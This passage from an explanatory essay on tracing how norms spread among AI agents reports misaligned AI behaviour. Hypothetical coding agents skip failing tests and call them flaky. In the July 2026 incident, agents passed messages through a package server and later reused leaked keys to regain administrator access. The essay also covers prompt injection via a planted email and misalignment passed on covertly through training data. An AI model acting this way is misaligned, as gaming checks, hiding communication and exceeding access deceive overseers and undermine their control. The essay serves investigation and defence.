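*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Fides, a system that implements this idea. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, and one email contains an order to forward private mail to a stranger. The email has the label U. Once the planning model has the email's text in its context, the policy blocks that model from sending mail to outside addresses. To avoid blocking harmless work, Fides can store the email in a variable and show the planning model only the variable's name. A second model with no tools can then read the email and return an answer in a fixed format. With suitable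 policies, Fides stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a test suite for this kind of planted instruction. Without policy checks, every design the researchers tried, including Fides, was vulnerable.

A related system, CaMeL, labels individual values. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model writes a plan in a restricted form of Python from the user's request alone. An interpreter then runs the plan and checks each tool call against the policy. Every value carries a list of its sources and a list of who may read it. Untrusted text can change a value but not the plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and Fides both keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context.

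These labels can rule out an influence without a rerun. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of such systems, guarantees that changing untrusted data cannot affect any value that tests as trusted. An investigator who finds the label T on a value can therefore rule out every untrusted text as an influence, as long as the system tracked all the routes from those texts to the value. The label U is much less informative because it shows only that something untrusted may have contributed, not what. After compaction, a single untrusted page can cause an entire summary to be labelled U. Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately, or tracking the sources of each claim.

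For drifted norms, a more basic problem is that trust labels protect against outsiders, while this habit spread among the firm's own agents. Agent A posted its tip on the firm's channel, so an ordinary policy would label the tip as trusted, and B's entry would inherit that label. To trace the habit, the labels would have to name the source, as CaMeL's do.

### Searching the five agents' graph

Suppose the firm had kept such a graph. The part that concerns skipped tests would contain these steps:

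- A's step used a failing test and A's instructions, and generated the message.
- B's memory process used the message, the test log and the old note, and generated the entry.
- C's step used the entry and another failing test, and generated a skipped test. A later step of C's generated the advice to D.
- D's step used C's advice and a failing test, and generated a skipped test.
- E's step used a failing test and E's instructions, and generated a skipped test.

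The engineer first searches backwards from C's skipped test. C's step leads to the entry, the entry to B's memory process, and that process to three texts. Two of them, the test log and the old note, contain no advice to skip anything. The third leads to A's step. The search ends there because A had read no message or memory that recommended skipping tests. A is therefore the first agent on record to suggest it, although the graph cannot show why A's model came up with the idea. The engineer would still need a rerun to find out whether C would have skipped the test without the entry.

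A forward search from A's message shows what else the message may have affected. It reaches B's entry, C's skipped test, C's advice and D's skipped test. It would also reach any other agent that had the message in its context, and any notes that C and D have written since. The engineer then has a list of things to clean up besides B's entry. Wang and colleagues would mark the entry as invalid but keep it in the record, so that later investigators can still follow the chain through it.

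The search may return too much, because it follows every route by which content could have travelled. If a route ends in a claim and nobody has judged whether the source supports that claim, Wang and colleagues add a "support-candidate" link, so that nobody mistakes a possible contribution for support.

The forward search never reaches E. If the records are complete, A's message did not cause E's habit, and the engineer should look at what E and A have in common, such as their instructions and their model.

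### What existing systems leave out

No system surveyed by Wang and colleagues could have produced this whole graph. Their survey reports three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with more than one use for it. Tools that check whether sources support a claim mostly cover retrieved documents and final answers, while tools that block dangerous actions often ignore whether the evidence supports them. Memory systems do particularly badly, and none of them fully handles conflicts between entries or checks entries against their evidence. The tracking systems that do better observe memory from outside, and their results do not last beyond the session, but B's process ran between sessions.

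The second gap is in testing. None of the 25 benchmark entries in the survey covers the whole chain from evidence through tools and memory to actions and repairs. Neither of the two memory benchmarks tests whether a stored memory can be traced to its source, so a firm choosing a memory product has no traceability scores to compare.

The third gap is the lack of protection against tampering. PROV-AGENT's description does not mention any such protection either. The survey built its sample by following citations from 15 starting works, so it may have missed some protected systems. Some newer designs protect their records, including Shah and Kathrotia's and the flight recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues.

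Protected records can still contain the wrong links. Bernstein's *ADR-009* (2026), a design document for software that coordinates coding agents, specifies a signed lineage entry for every file an agent writes, separate from the log of tool calls. Each entry lists the hashes of its "parents". A new file has no parents, an ordinary edit has one, and a merge has two or more. A parent is an earlier version of the same file (the Update relation in the table above), not a text that the agent read. If B had saved its advice as a new file, the entry would have had no parents. The design also leaves separate memory products to audit their own entries.

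Wang and colleagues add that signing a graph does not make its inferred links correct. If B's process wrongly reported that its entry came from the test log alone, and the harness signed that report, the false link would be tamper-evident. They therefore want every link to be labeled as logged by the harness, inferred later, or declared by the agent.

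## The case that dispositions pass through training, where message logs do not look

The engineer's graph ends at agent E. More signatures or more kinds of link would not help, because whatever inclined E to skip the test may have been in the model's weights before the firm started logging.

People who would look at training first expect many drifted norms to resemble E's habit. Once training has changed a model's weights, every agent running on them starts with the same disposition, whichever firm uses the model. A firm's message log begins too late to show how the disposition arose. Even the training texts may not reveal it. In some experiments, researchers had every text that gave a model its new trait and still couldn't find the trait by reading them.

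### Owls in number sequences

This is the subliminal learning mentioned earlier. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, produced it as follows:

1. They gave a model a trait, either with an instruction to love owls or by training it further. This model is the teacher.
2. They had the teacher continue sequences of numbers.
3. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format.
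4. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. This copy, the student, never saw the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student for its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

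The same procedure that passed on a fondness for owls also transmitted misalignment, meaning a tendency to act against what developers and users want. A student trained on a misaligned teacher's numbers gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or worked through maths problems. In the maths case, Cloud and colleagues kept only correct solutions with unobjectionable reasoning, and the student still became misaligned.

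The researchers then looked for the trait in the data. Language models instructed to classify the texts could not reliably detect it. Putting the examples into a model's context, without training on them, did not reliably reveal it either. The researchers also read many of the examples and found no sign of it.

The best evidence that the numbers have no hidden meaning comes from students built on other models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. If the sequences contained a hidden reference to "owl", Qwen2.5 should have been able to pick that up too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other. The researchers think this is probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

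### Why a shared starting point matters

Models learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Cloud and colleagues proved that a single, small enough step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, provided both models started from the same weights. This holds whatever the training data is about.

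A simplified version, which measures error as a squared difference, shows why. Suppose both models start from weights θ₀ and the teacher's trait is a small change d, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. For a given input, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. Then

teacher's output − student's output ≈ J d

A training step of size η that shrinks this gap changes the student's weights by

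s = η Jᵀ J d

To see whether s points the same way as d, multiply the two:

d · s = η |J d|²

A square is never negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. The input affects only J, so this holds whether the training data is numbers or essays about owls.

The first line holds because the two models start from the same weights and so differ only by the small change d. If the student had started from other weights, the gap between the outputs would reflect every difference between the two models, and closing it would not reproduce d. Weights at the same position in two unrelated models can have quite different functions.

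The theorem establishes the direction of the student's change but not its size, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will ever visibly prefer owls. It also doesn't strictly cover the best-known experiment, because a teacher that is only instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student, which makes d zero. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) summarises one explanation for that case, in which the student learns a fixed shift in its internal activity that imitates the effect of the instruction.

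### Is it an artifact?

Other researchers soon found that the effect was easy to lose. For simple preferences, *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that teachers with a written instruction produced meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested. The sharpest criticism came in June 2026 from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, which varied the "rank" of the LoRA add-on, or how many independent directions of change it allows. The effect peaked at middle ranks, faded at low and high ones, and vanished when the researchers trained all the weights.

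In the same experiments, how often a student showed its teacher's preference depended strongly on the system prompt. One student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When it was tested with that prompt, 97.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal contained "wolf", the teacher's favourite. With a prompt that called it Qwen, the figure was 0.9%, so an investigator who tested it only with that prompt would have missed this preference.

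In November 2026, Feng and colleagues overturned the claim about LoRA. The earlier comparison had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, but low ranks need larger steps. With a suitable rate at each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, and a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, the fully trained student and students at every rank tested acquired the preference strongly. Repeating a small set of sequences many times did not have the same effect.

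Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly, so their figures show that the effect is possible but not how common it is. But the effect persists in full training on a large dataset, which is much closer to how developers build models than training a small add-on on 10,000 examples. The criticism still holds in part, because nobody can yet predict from a dataset whether it will pass on a trait. The same data may have almost no effect under some training choices and a large effect under others, so a record of the data alone would not be enough.

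Rewriting the data does not reliably prevent the transfer of a trait. In tests reported in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), paraphrased data still passed on the trait in many configurations. Freezing some of the student model's layers during training only partly reduced the transfer, and the more layers the researchers froze, the less the student learned of its actual task.

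### Ordinary text crosses between model families

Two later experiments suggest that traits can pass between models without a common ancestor, so a firm may not be able to protect itself by training on another company's output. In *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a Gemma model was instructed to fill its answers to open-ended questions with affection for Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. The researchers filtered out every explicit or implied mention of the subject, and the remaining answers looked normal. Qwen and OLMo students trained on these answers still came to favour the chosen subject. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) extends this to four student models, including GPT-4.1. The attack worked in nearly all combinations of student and subject, while students trained on clean data showed almost no such preference.

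This seems to be a different phenomenon. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up work found that the filtered answers keep slight traces of the preference, which people and language models can often identify by reading them. In *Covert Influence Between Language Models*, Shah, Chooi and colleagues tested the difference by measuring how far each text pushed a model's internal activity in the direction associated with liking a given animal. High scores predicted strong transfer for ordinary text, but scores did not predict transfer for numbers, even though it still occurred. They conclude that the influence hardest for people to detect is also the hardest to pass between model families.

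This is fairly good news for an investigator, because a trait passed on by an unrelated model has probably left something readable in the training data. If nothing readable is there, the trait probably came from a closely related model, and a developer should know which models those are.

### What needs training and what doesn't

In the subliminal learning experiments with numbers, the student models changed because researchers trained them on the teacher's output. An agent that only reads such numbers keeps the same weights, so the experiments don't show that agents can pass dispositions to one another just by exchanging innocent numbers on a shared channel.

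Shah and colleagues compared three ways for one model to influence another. In the first, the receiver trains on the sender's text, as above. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the receiver writes its own text, and training pushes its probability for each next word towards the sender's. The researchers told a sender to answer English questions in Hindi, but blocked Hindi from the probabilities it passed on. With well-chosen prompts, 83% of the smaller receiver's test answers still had at least 30% of their characters in Hindi script, even though the training data showed only the prompts.

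The third way is through context alone. Shah and colleagues had a model write 100 neutral system prompts, discarded any that a second model judged to favour either option in a two-way choice, and added the rest to the receiver's instructions. In the most extreme result, one prompt raised the share of runs that chose the less favoured option from 3% to 58%. That prompt was the most effective of 100, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one. The prompts influenced the choice through framing, word choice and emphasis, which a reader could usually spot afterwards.

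Openly stated ideas also spread without training. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals that one agent passes to others in ordinary messages and that survive in files after an agent's context resets. These goals failed to spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

| Source | What carries the trait | Is training needed? | Can a reader find the trait in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
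| Cloud and colleagues | Number sequences, code, maths solutions | Yes | No |
| *Phantom Transfer* | Ordinary answers with all mentions filtered out | Yes | Often |
| Shah and colleagues | A sender's probabilities for each next word | Yes | No |
| Shah and colleagues | Neutral-looking instructions | No | Usually, with hindsight |
| *Mind Viruses* | Open messages and files | No | Yes |

A complete message log would therefore contain the carrier in the last two cases. The boundary may not be perfectly sharp, since *Mind Viruses* also cites a study in which interacting agents shift one another's dispositions through subliminal signals. But on the evidence here, an engineer who finds only numbers in a channel has little reason to suspect them unless the developer later trains a model on that channel's history.

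### From the trait back to the teacher

Suppose a developer finds an unwanted trait in a new model and wants to know which training data caused it. If the developer can guess what instruction the teacher had, Shah and colleagues offer a way to rank the data. For an answer of n words (strictly, tokens, which can be parts of words), the score is

score = (1/n) × Σ [log P(word | instruction, prompt, earlier words) − log P(word | prompt, earlier words)]

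The score is the average amount by which the instruction makes each word more likely. In the number experiments, students trained on the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences acquired the trait more strongly than students trained on a random 10,000. For most animals, the lowest-scoring sequences had a negligible effect. Researchers can use the score to identify influential examples that look like any others, but only if they already have a trait in mind and can run the sending model.

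The trait the developer sees may also be the wrong one to search for. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave each teacher one of 30 preferences, such as a favourite colour, and measured how training changed the student's probability of naming each of the 30. In 678 of 900 cases, some other preference gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". The gains were concentrated among similar traits, so the developer would probably still be searching for something close to the teacher's trait. All the teachers and students shared a base model, and nobody has shown that training on one complex work habit can strengthen another in the same way. If it can, a model that labels failing tests as flaky might have had a teacher that only preferred to finish quickly.

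Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to do without the guess. Their method relies on one teacher having produced several datasets on different subjects. They train the same base model separately on each dataset and record how the weights change:

Δ(j) = weights after training on dataset j − weights of the base model

Skills should vary between these updates, because a coding dataset and a dialogue dataset teach different things. A trait that the teacher puts into everything should appear in all of them to about the same degree. The method therefore takes the average update, Δ̄, and scales down whatever varies between datasets:

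estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ Δ̄

where S is a matrix that records how much the updates differ from their average. The investigator then exaggerates this direction in the model and watches what it begins to talk about. In the experiments, models started mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in answers on unrelated subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance.

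Egan and colleagues point out that their formula always returns a direction, whether or not a trait exists. They also assume that the trait does not help with the tasks, which is plausible for a favourite animal but much less so for skipping tests. Skipping tests leads to passing scores in coding data and is irrelevant elsewhere, so the habit would vary between datasets as a skill does. The method may well therefore miss the sort of habit the engineer cares about.

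### The message board that came back

The July 2026 incident is the main case in which a developer has traced a norm among working agents to training. The suspected cause is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded some runs in which agents had found unauthorised ways to communicate. The incident didn't involve hidden signals.

Two months earlier, during a training run on May 12, an agent that lacked a file left a note on Artifactory, the internal server from which OpenAI's agents install software packages. According to OpenAI's technical report, the note read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, and the server became a message board. The internal research model that later drove most of the incident was in training while this board existed.

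On July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which cleared the board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company told Wijk and colleagues that it had switched to a fresh copy of the server on July 6, and that this erased every message. New test runs started on the evening of July 7. By the next afternoon agents were exchanging messages again, and later that day another agent, unaware of the earlier board, set up the main one used in the attack. Agents had previously written notes in files, but now they put messages in directory names.

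To explain this, OpenAI had monitoring models review the agents' written reasoning from training. They found rare cases in which agents with no collaboration tool had used side channels. Typically, one agent left a note as a memory aid, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI believes that the behaviour began as generalisation from multi-agent training, in which models have an official collaboration tool and do better when they cooperate, and that training then reinforced it.

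OpenAI also measured unauthorised communication during one of the training runs that contributed to the model. It reports that the overall rate stayed roughly level, while the more serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

The board's return is good evidence that the norm did not depend on surviving messages. A perfect log of the new server would have traced the main board only as far as its founder's first post, much as the engineer's graph stops at A. The log would have been correct, but an operator who concluded that the founder was the source and removed it would very likely have seen another agent take its place, since other agents had already started a board that day without the founder's help.

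It is much less certain that training was the reason. Besides sharing weights, many of the July agents had impossible tasks, and all could see a shared server with traces of other agents on it. Perhaps any sufficiently capable model would have thought of leaving a message there. The founder's reasoning is compatible with this. The founder noticed that it could create directories, then that other agents were using the same server, and only then that it could ask them for help. Nobody has published the obvious comparison, which is to give a checkpoint from before May the same tasks and the same empty server.

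The rise in serious cases is ambiguous too. Agents may have become more inclined to share data, or the board may have accumulated more data worth sharing as training went on. OpenAI took the measurement from a single run, after tuning its monitors to find this kind of behaviour.

Something may also have survived the rebuild elsewhere. No evidence points to that for July 8, but agents do pick up what others leave behind. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running a different internal model found code and key material from the earlier attack in the server's cache and used them to regain administrator access. That transfer went through files and involved no training.

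Outsiders have not been able to check the training explanation. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and the investigators could not query the internal research model. METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three investigators work, wants future inquiries to examine whether a behaviour goes back to specific reinforcement learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

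### Which model made the data, and which weights came from where

Answering those questions requires records that a firm using agents doesn't have and a developer may not have kept. In the provenance graph, a training run is an activity that uses datasets and an earlier checkpoint to generate a new checkpoint. The run, the datasets and both checkpoints each need an entry.

The most important field in a dataset's record is the model that produced the data, including its exact checkpoint and instructions at the time. Ordinary data records mainly describe content and filtering, but in the number experiments the content contained nothing suspicious and the filter worked as intended. Only the teacher model's identity would have given an investigator a reason to look further.

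The entry for a training run should include its settings, since these determine whether a trait passes, and the system prompt, since a trait may show up only under that prompt. For reinforcement learning, it should also include the tasks, the grading rules and the attempts that earned rewards. These records could show that an agent was rewarded for using a side channel or skipping a test.

For weights, the record should list each model's parent. Outsiders had to guess that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o share a checkpoint, although sharing one determines whether one model can pass hidden traits to the other. The July incident shows that developers also need this list. By July 23, staff had reported that all work with the affected family of models was shut down, but OpenAI says they found and stopped one more checkpoint on July 29. The company also halted training of models derived from the internal research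 model, which required knowing which models those were.

The checkpoints matter most, because a saved checkpoint can be run again. If a developer keeps one from every stage of training, it can give each the same task in an empty environment and see at which stage the behaviour appears. OpenAI has put the affected checkpoints into restricted storage, so this test may still be possible for the message board. Hashing and anchoring work for weights and datasets as they do for messages. With an anchored hash, an outside investigator could verify that the checkpoint supplied in September is the one the developer saved in June. The hash would not show whether the developer saved every checkpoint or labelled them correctly.

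The engineer could ask the developer to test E's habit the same way. The developer would run the checkpoints from before and after training on coding tasks many times each, giving them E's instructions and a failing test but no messages from other agents. If only the later checkpoint regularly marks the test as flaky, the habit came from that stage of training. If both do, the habit has another source, perhaps the many human discussions of flaky tests in the model's earlier training data, or the instructions the firm wrote for E.

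## The case that some norms have no single origin

By running old checkpoints, the engineer may learn whether training gave E its habit. But this test, like the search for A's message, assumes that the habit has a source and that a good enough record would contain it. Experiments on how groups of language models settle on conventions give reasons to doubt this.

Suppose the firm has 24 agents instead of five. In the first week they excuse skipped tests with the labels "flaky", "known issue", "slow machine" and "environment problem". By the fourth week they all write "flaky". The log is complete, signed and anchored, and it contains the first use of "flaky" as well as the first use of "known issue", which seemed just as likely to spread at the time. An engineer who names the first agent to write "flaky" as the source still has to explain why the agents all adopted that label.

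On this view, some norms have no single origin because each arose from dozens of small events together, most of which could have gone differently without changing the outcome. A complete record would list all of these events, but no single one would be the norm's source.

### An urn with a perfect record

Pólya's urn, an example from probability theory, shows how this can happen. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this thousands of times, writing down every draw. The share of red balls swings widely at first, then settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

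Suppose a run ends with 80% red balls, and its first draw was red. That draw left two red balls and one blue in the urn. The expected final share of red always equals the current share, so the first draw raised that expectation only from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance of a final red majority rose from 1/2 to 3/4, so one in four runs with a red first draw ends up mostly blue.

Later draws matter less, but there are many of them. Changing draw number k from blue to red raises the expected final share of red by

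1/(k + 2)

which is 1/3 for the first draw, 1/4 for the second, 1/12 for the tenth and 1/102 for the hundredth. Measured as variance, the first draw removes on average a third of the uncertainty about the final share, and all the later draws together remove the other two thirds.

The 80% has many causes here. But an investigator who had to name one entry as the cause could only pick the first draw, which would leave most of the result unexplained.

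### The naming game

The urn never reaches full agreement, whereas groups of agents often do. The standard model of how they manage it without a leader is the naming game. Its simplest version dates from 2006, when Baronchelli, Felici and colleagues, in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, defined it for N simple software agents that need a name for one object. Each agent keeps a list of words, which is empty at the start. In every game, the computer picks two agents at random, a speaker and a hearer:

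1. The speaker transmits a random word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
2. If the hearer's list already contains the word, the game succeeds, and both agents delete all their other words.
3. If it doesn't, the game fails, and the hearer adds the word to its list.

With 1,000 agents, about 500 different words are in circulation at the peak. Hardly any games succeed for a long time, then one word takes over quite suddenly, until every agent has only that word. The most common word is most likely to produce a success, and each success deletes some of the competing words, so a small lead tends to grow. The number of games needed for agreement grows roughly as N^(3/2), so a group 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many games. The takeover is even more abrupt in larger groups, relative to the total time needed for agreement.

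The rules treat all words alike, so nothing about the winning word explains why it won. A log of the run would record its inventor, along with the inventors of about 499 words that disappeared.

### Language models agree on a letter

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) replaced these simple agents with language models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A group usually had 24 agents, all running the same model. The experimenters paired agents at random, and each agent chose one of ten letters, listed in random order in its prompt. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt included the agent's last five interactions but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a group.

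Groups of agents on all four models settled on a single letter, all by round 15 except those on Llama 2. With Llama 3, groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from the whole alphabet.

In this set-up, each agent remembers only its last five interactions, so the earliest choices leave every agent's context well before the group agrees. Those choices can still affect the result, but only through the choices other agents made in response. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, use the same kind of memory and describe a trade-off in which a short memory makes agents responsive to recent events but easily misled by noise, while a long one preserves outdated information.

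Some letters were more likely to win than others. When the only choices were Q and M, agents with empty memories chose each about half the time. Yet groups settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, and 36 of 40 with Llama 2. Claude's groups settled on M in 26 of 40, which could be luck, since 40 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

The researchers found how the preference arises in Llama 3.1. Agents almost always repeat a letter that has just matched and almost always switch after a mismatch, but after two mismatches in a row they favor M. An agent that has failed with M and then Q goes back to M 85% of the time, while one that has failed with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third interaction, agents choose M about 56% of the time, and every match on M then reinforces the preference.

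An engineer with the full log of such a run would find no message recommending M and no agent that preferred it at the start. Testing agents one at a time with empty memories wouldn't reveal the preference either, because it appears only after certain sequences of matches and mismatches.

### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that anything emerged in these experiments. They object that the simulation code contains the naming game's deletion rule, which makes further matches on the same word more likely. Their main objection is that the models' training data probably included the research that the experiment was meant to reproduce. They showed the prompt to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and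 answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that play would converge on one choice. Agents would leave the same log whether they worked out a convention themselves or reproduced one from their training data.

*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) argues that the models identify a different game. Asked five times whether it was facing one player or a whole population, each model answered one player every time. With a single partner, it makes sense to stick with the first word that works. In a group, this would lead different pairs to settle on different words, and the group would never agree. The reply also points to results that textbook play doesn't explain. In some runs a small minority overturned an established word, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began in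 agreement on Q switched to M without outside influence.

The reply is convincing about which word wins. Training data may well have taught the models to seek agreement, but the literature on coordination games gives no reason to favour M over Q. The deletion rule also matters less than it seems to, because in later simulations by the same researchers, agents lose only their oldest interaction and most groups still agree. The reply is weaker on whether agents would form conventions on their own. As Anagnou and Salge point out, the experimenters supplied the points that reward matching, so the result shows that models can sustain a convention when they are rewarded for it, but not which conventions they would form without a reward. Barrie and Törnberg would find a new game that no model could have read about more persuasive. They doubt that disguising the old one with unusual symbols would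 be enough.

The prompt can also help agents to agree. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that groups still formed conventions when each agent received the same names in its own order, but seven of the eight models took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, and the eighth no longer managed it reliably. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the list for every agent, so this doesn't undermine their result. But it suggests another explanation for the firm's label. If all 24 agents read an instruction file that lists "flaky" first, they could converge on it with little influence from one another's messages.

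### In large groups the winner is fixed

Chance decides the winner only in small enough groups. Flint, Aiello and colleagues tested this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), using four models and eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short". Running thousands of language models at once would have taken too much computation, so they extracted each model's probability of choosing either word in every possible state of memory. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are only 1,365 states, so a table with that many rows can stand in for an agent.

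In a small group, a word that gains an early lead by chance soon fills most agents' memories, so identical groups can end up with different words. As groups grow, the same word wins more often, and above a certain size it wins every run that reaches agreement. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs won by "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and then 100% as the groups got larger. The threshold at which the winner became certain ranged from 2 agents, for one pair of words with Llama 3.1, to about 10,000, for another pair with a Qwen model. A group as large as the one on the July 2026 message board, which had its own conventions and about 1,200 agents, could be above or below its threshold.

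For very large groups, the researchers can calculate the winner without simulating a single conversation. Let x(k) be the share of agents whose memory is in state k. Then

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) x(j) P(k | i, j)

where the sum covers all pairs of states i and j, and P(k | i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The equation needs only the starting shares and the model's tendencies, which determine P. It has no term for any particular agent or message, because in a large group the lucky streaks of the two words cancel out.

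The word a group settles on isn't always the one that single agents prefer. Single Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". With "her" and "his", single agents on all four models have nearly the same preferences, yet groups on Qwen and Phi tend to choose "her" and groups on GPT-4o and Llama choose "his". An engineer who tested only single agents could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't affect which word a group chooses.

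Anagnou and Salge deny that such a fixed outcome is a norm, since they define a norm as something similar groups could have settled differently. They accept the letters chosen by groups of 24 as norms, with some hesitation because of the strong bias towards certain letters. When every rerun gives the same word, they call the result "social scaffolding", meaning that members sustain it by influencing one another, but it could not have turned out differently. They compare this to trading firms racing to build faster links between Chicago and New York, where competition pushes every such market towards the highest speed that technology allows. By contrast, price-setting algorithms settled on different prices across 1,000 simulations with identical settings, although they learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

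The test behind the definition is useful to a firm with bugs reaching its customers, even if the firm doesn't care whether its problem counts as a norm. If reruns produce different outcomes, earlier events affected the result, and the log is worth searching even though many events contributed. If every rerun produces the same outcome, deleting the message that first used the label would have changed nothing. The engineer should then look at the model, the instructions and the way the agents interact.

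### Minorities that overturn a convention

Some changes do have a source that a log would reveal. In another experiment, Flint Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one letter, so that the whole group agreed on it. They then made some agents always use the other letter, whatever their partners did. With enough of these committed agents, the rest of the group switched to their letter.

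| Model | Agents in the group | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 | 11 |

The share of committed agents needed to establish a new convention ranges from zero to two thirds of the group, depending on the model and on which letter the group started with. The threshold is about 25% in experiments with people and 10–40% in theoretical models. The committed agents would be easy to spot in a log because they never change their letter after a mismatch. It would be reasonable to call them, collectively, the origin of the new convention.

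Blaming any one of the committed agents is harder. Suppose a Claude group contains exactly five of them and chance plays no role. If the engineer reruns events without one of the five, the old letter survives, so each of them passes the usual test for a cause. If there are six, the other five are still enough whichever one the engineer removes, so none of the six passes. To avoid wrongly ruling out all six, the engineer has to remove several agents at once. A group of 24 has almost 17 million possible subsets, so the engineer would need to use the log to choose which ones to try.

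Who talks to whom also matters. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) placed 10,000 simulated agents in networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. On the most uneven network, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3% if they held the best-connected positions, 16% if they held random ones, and 35% if they held the least-connected ones. A committed agent's influence therefore depends heavily on its position in the network, which an engineer can't tell from the wording of its messages.

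The network occasionally changed which word won. A population of 10,000 GPT-4o agents always settled on "she" over "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" won 95% of runs when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs under all conditions. Still, a record that omits who could read which channel may lack the fact that decided the outcome.

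### First use, tipping point and cause

"Where did this norm start?" can ask for three different things. The first use is the earliest time an agent behaved in the new way, and a complete log gives it directly. The tipping point is the stage at which so many agents have taken up the behaviour that it will very probably take over. This is a fact about the whole group, and the message that carries the group past that stage may be no different from the ones before it. A cause is an event without which the norm would have been less likely. Its effect is

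P(norm | the event happens) − P(norm | the event does not happen)

with everything before the event held the same. In the urn, the first draw's effect on the chance of a red majority is 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2.

Knowing which agents first adopted a behavior can explain little about why it spread. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) built networks of 1,000 agents and chose the first sharers of a political post at random. The other agents decided whether to share it after seeing how many of their contacts had. On a sparse network, a post supporting gun rights reached about 73% of agents when only about 1.6% had shared it at the start. The reach of the other three posts, two on migration and one on defunding the police, grew gradually with the number of first sharers.

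The difference came from how the other agents responded, since the first sharers had no special qualities. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82% of the time if it was the gun-rights post and at most 23% of the time if it was any of the others. An investigator who traced the gun-rights post back to its first sharers would still not know why it spread.

The same applies to the firm's label. Suppose that 30% of reruns starting just before the first use of "flaky" end with that label, compared with 25% when that first use is removed. Suppose also that 95% of reruns starting from the second Friday end with it. The first use then had a small effect, and sometime before that Friday the label became the very likely outcome. Statistical tests for copying could help show that agents were picking up the label from one another, but not which of them made the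 difference.

### What snapshots and reruns can recover

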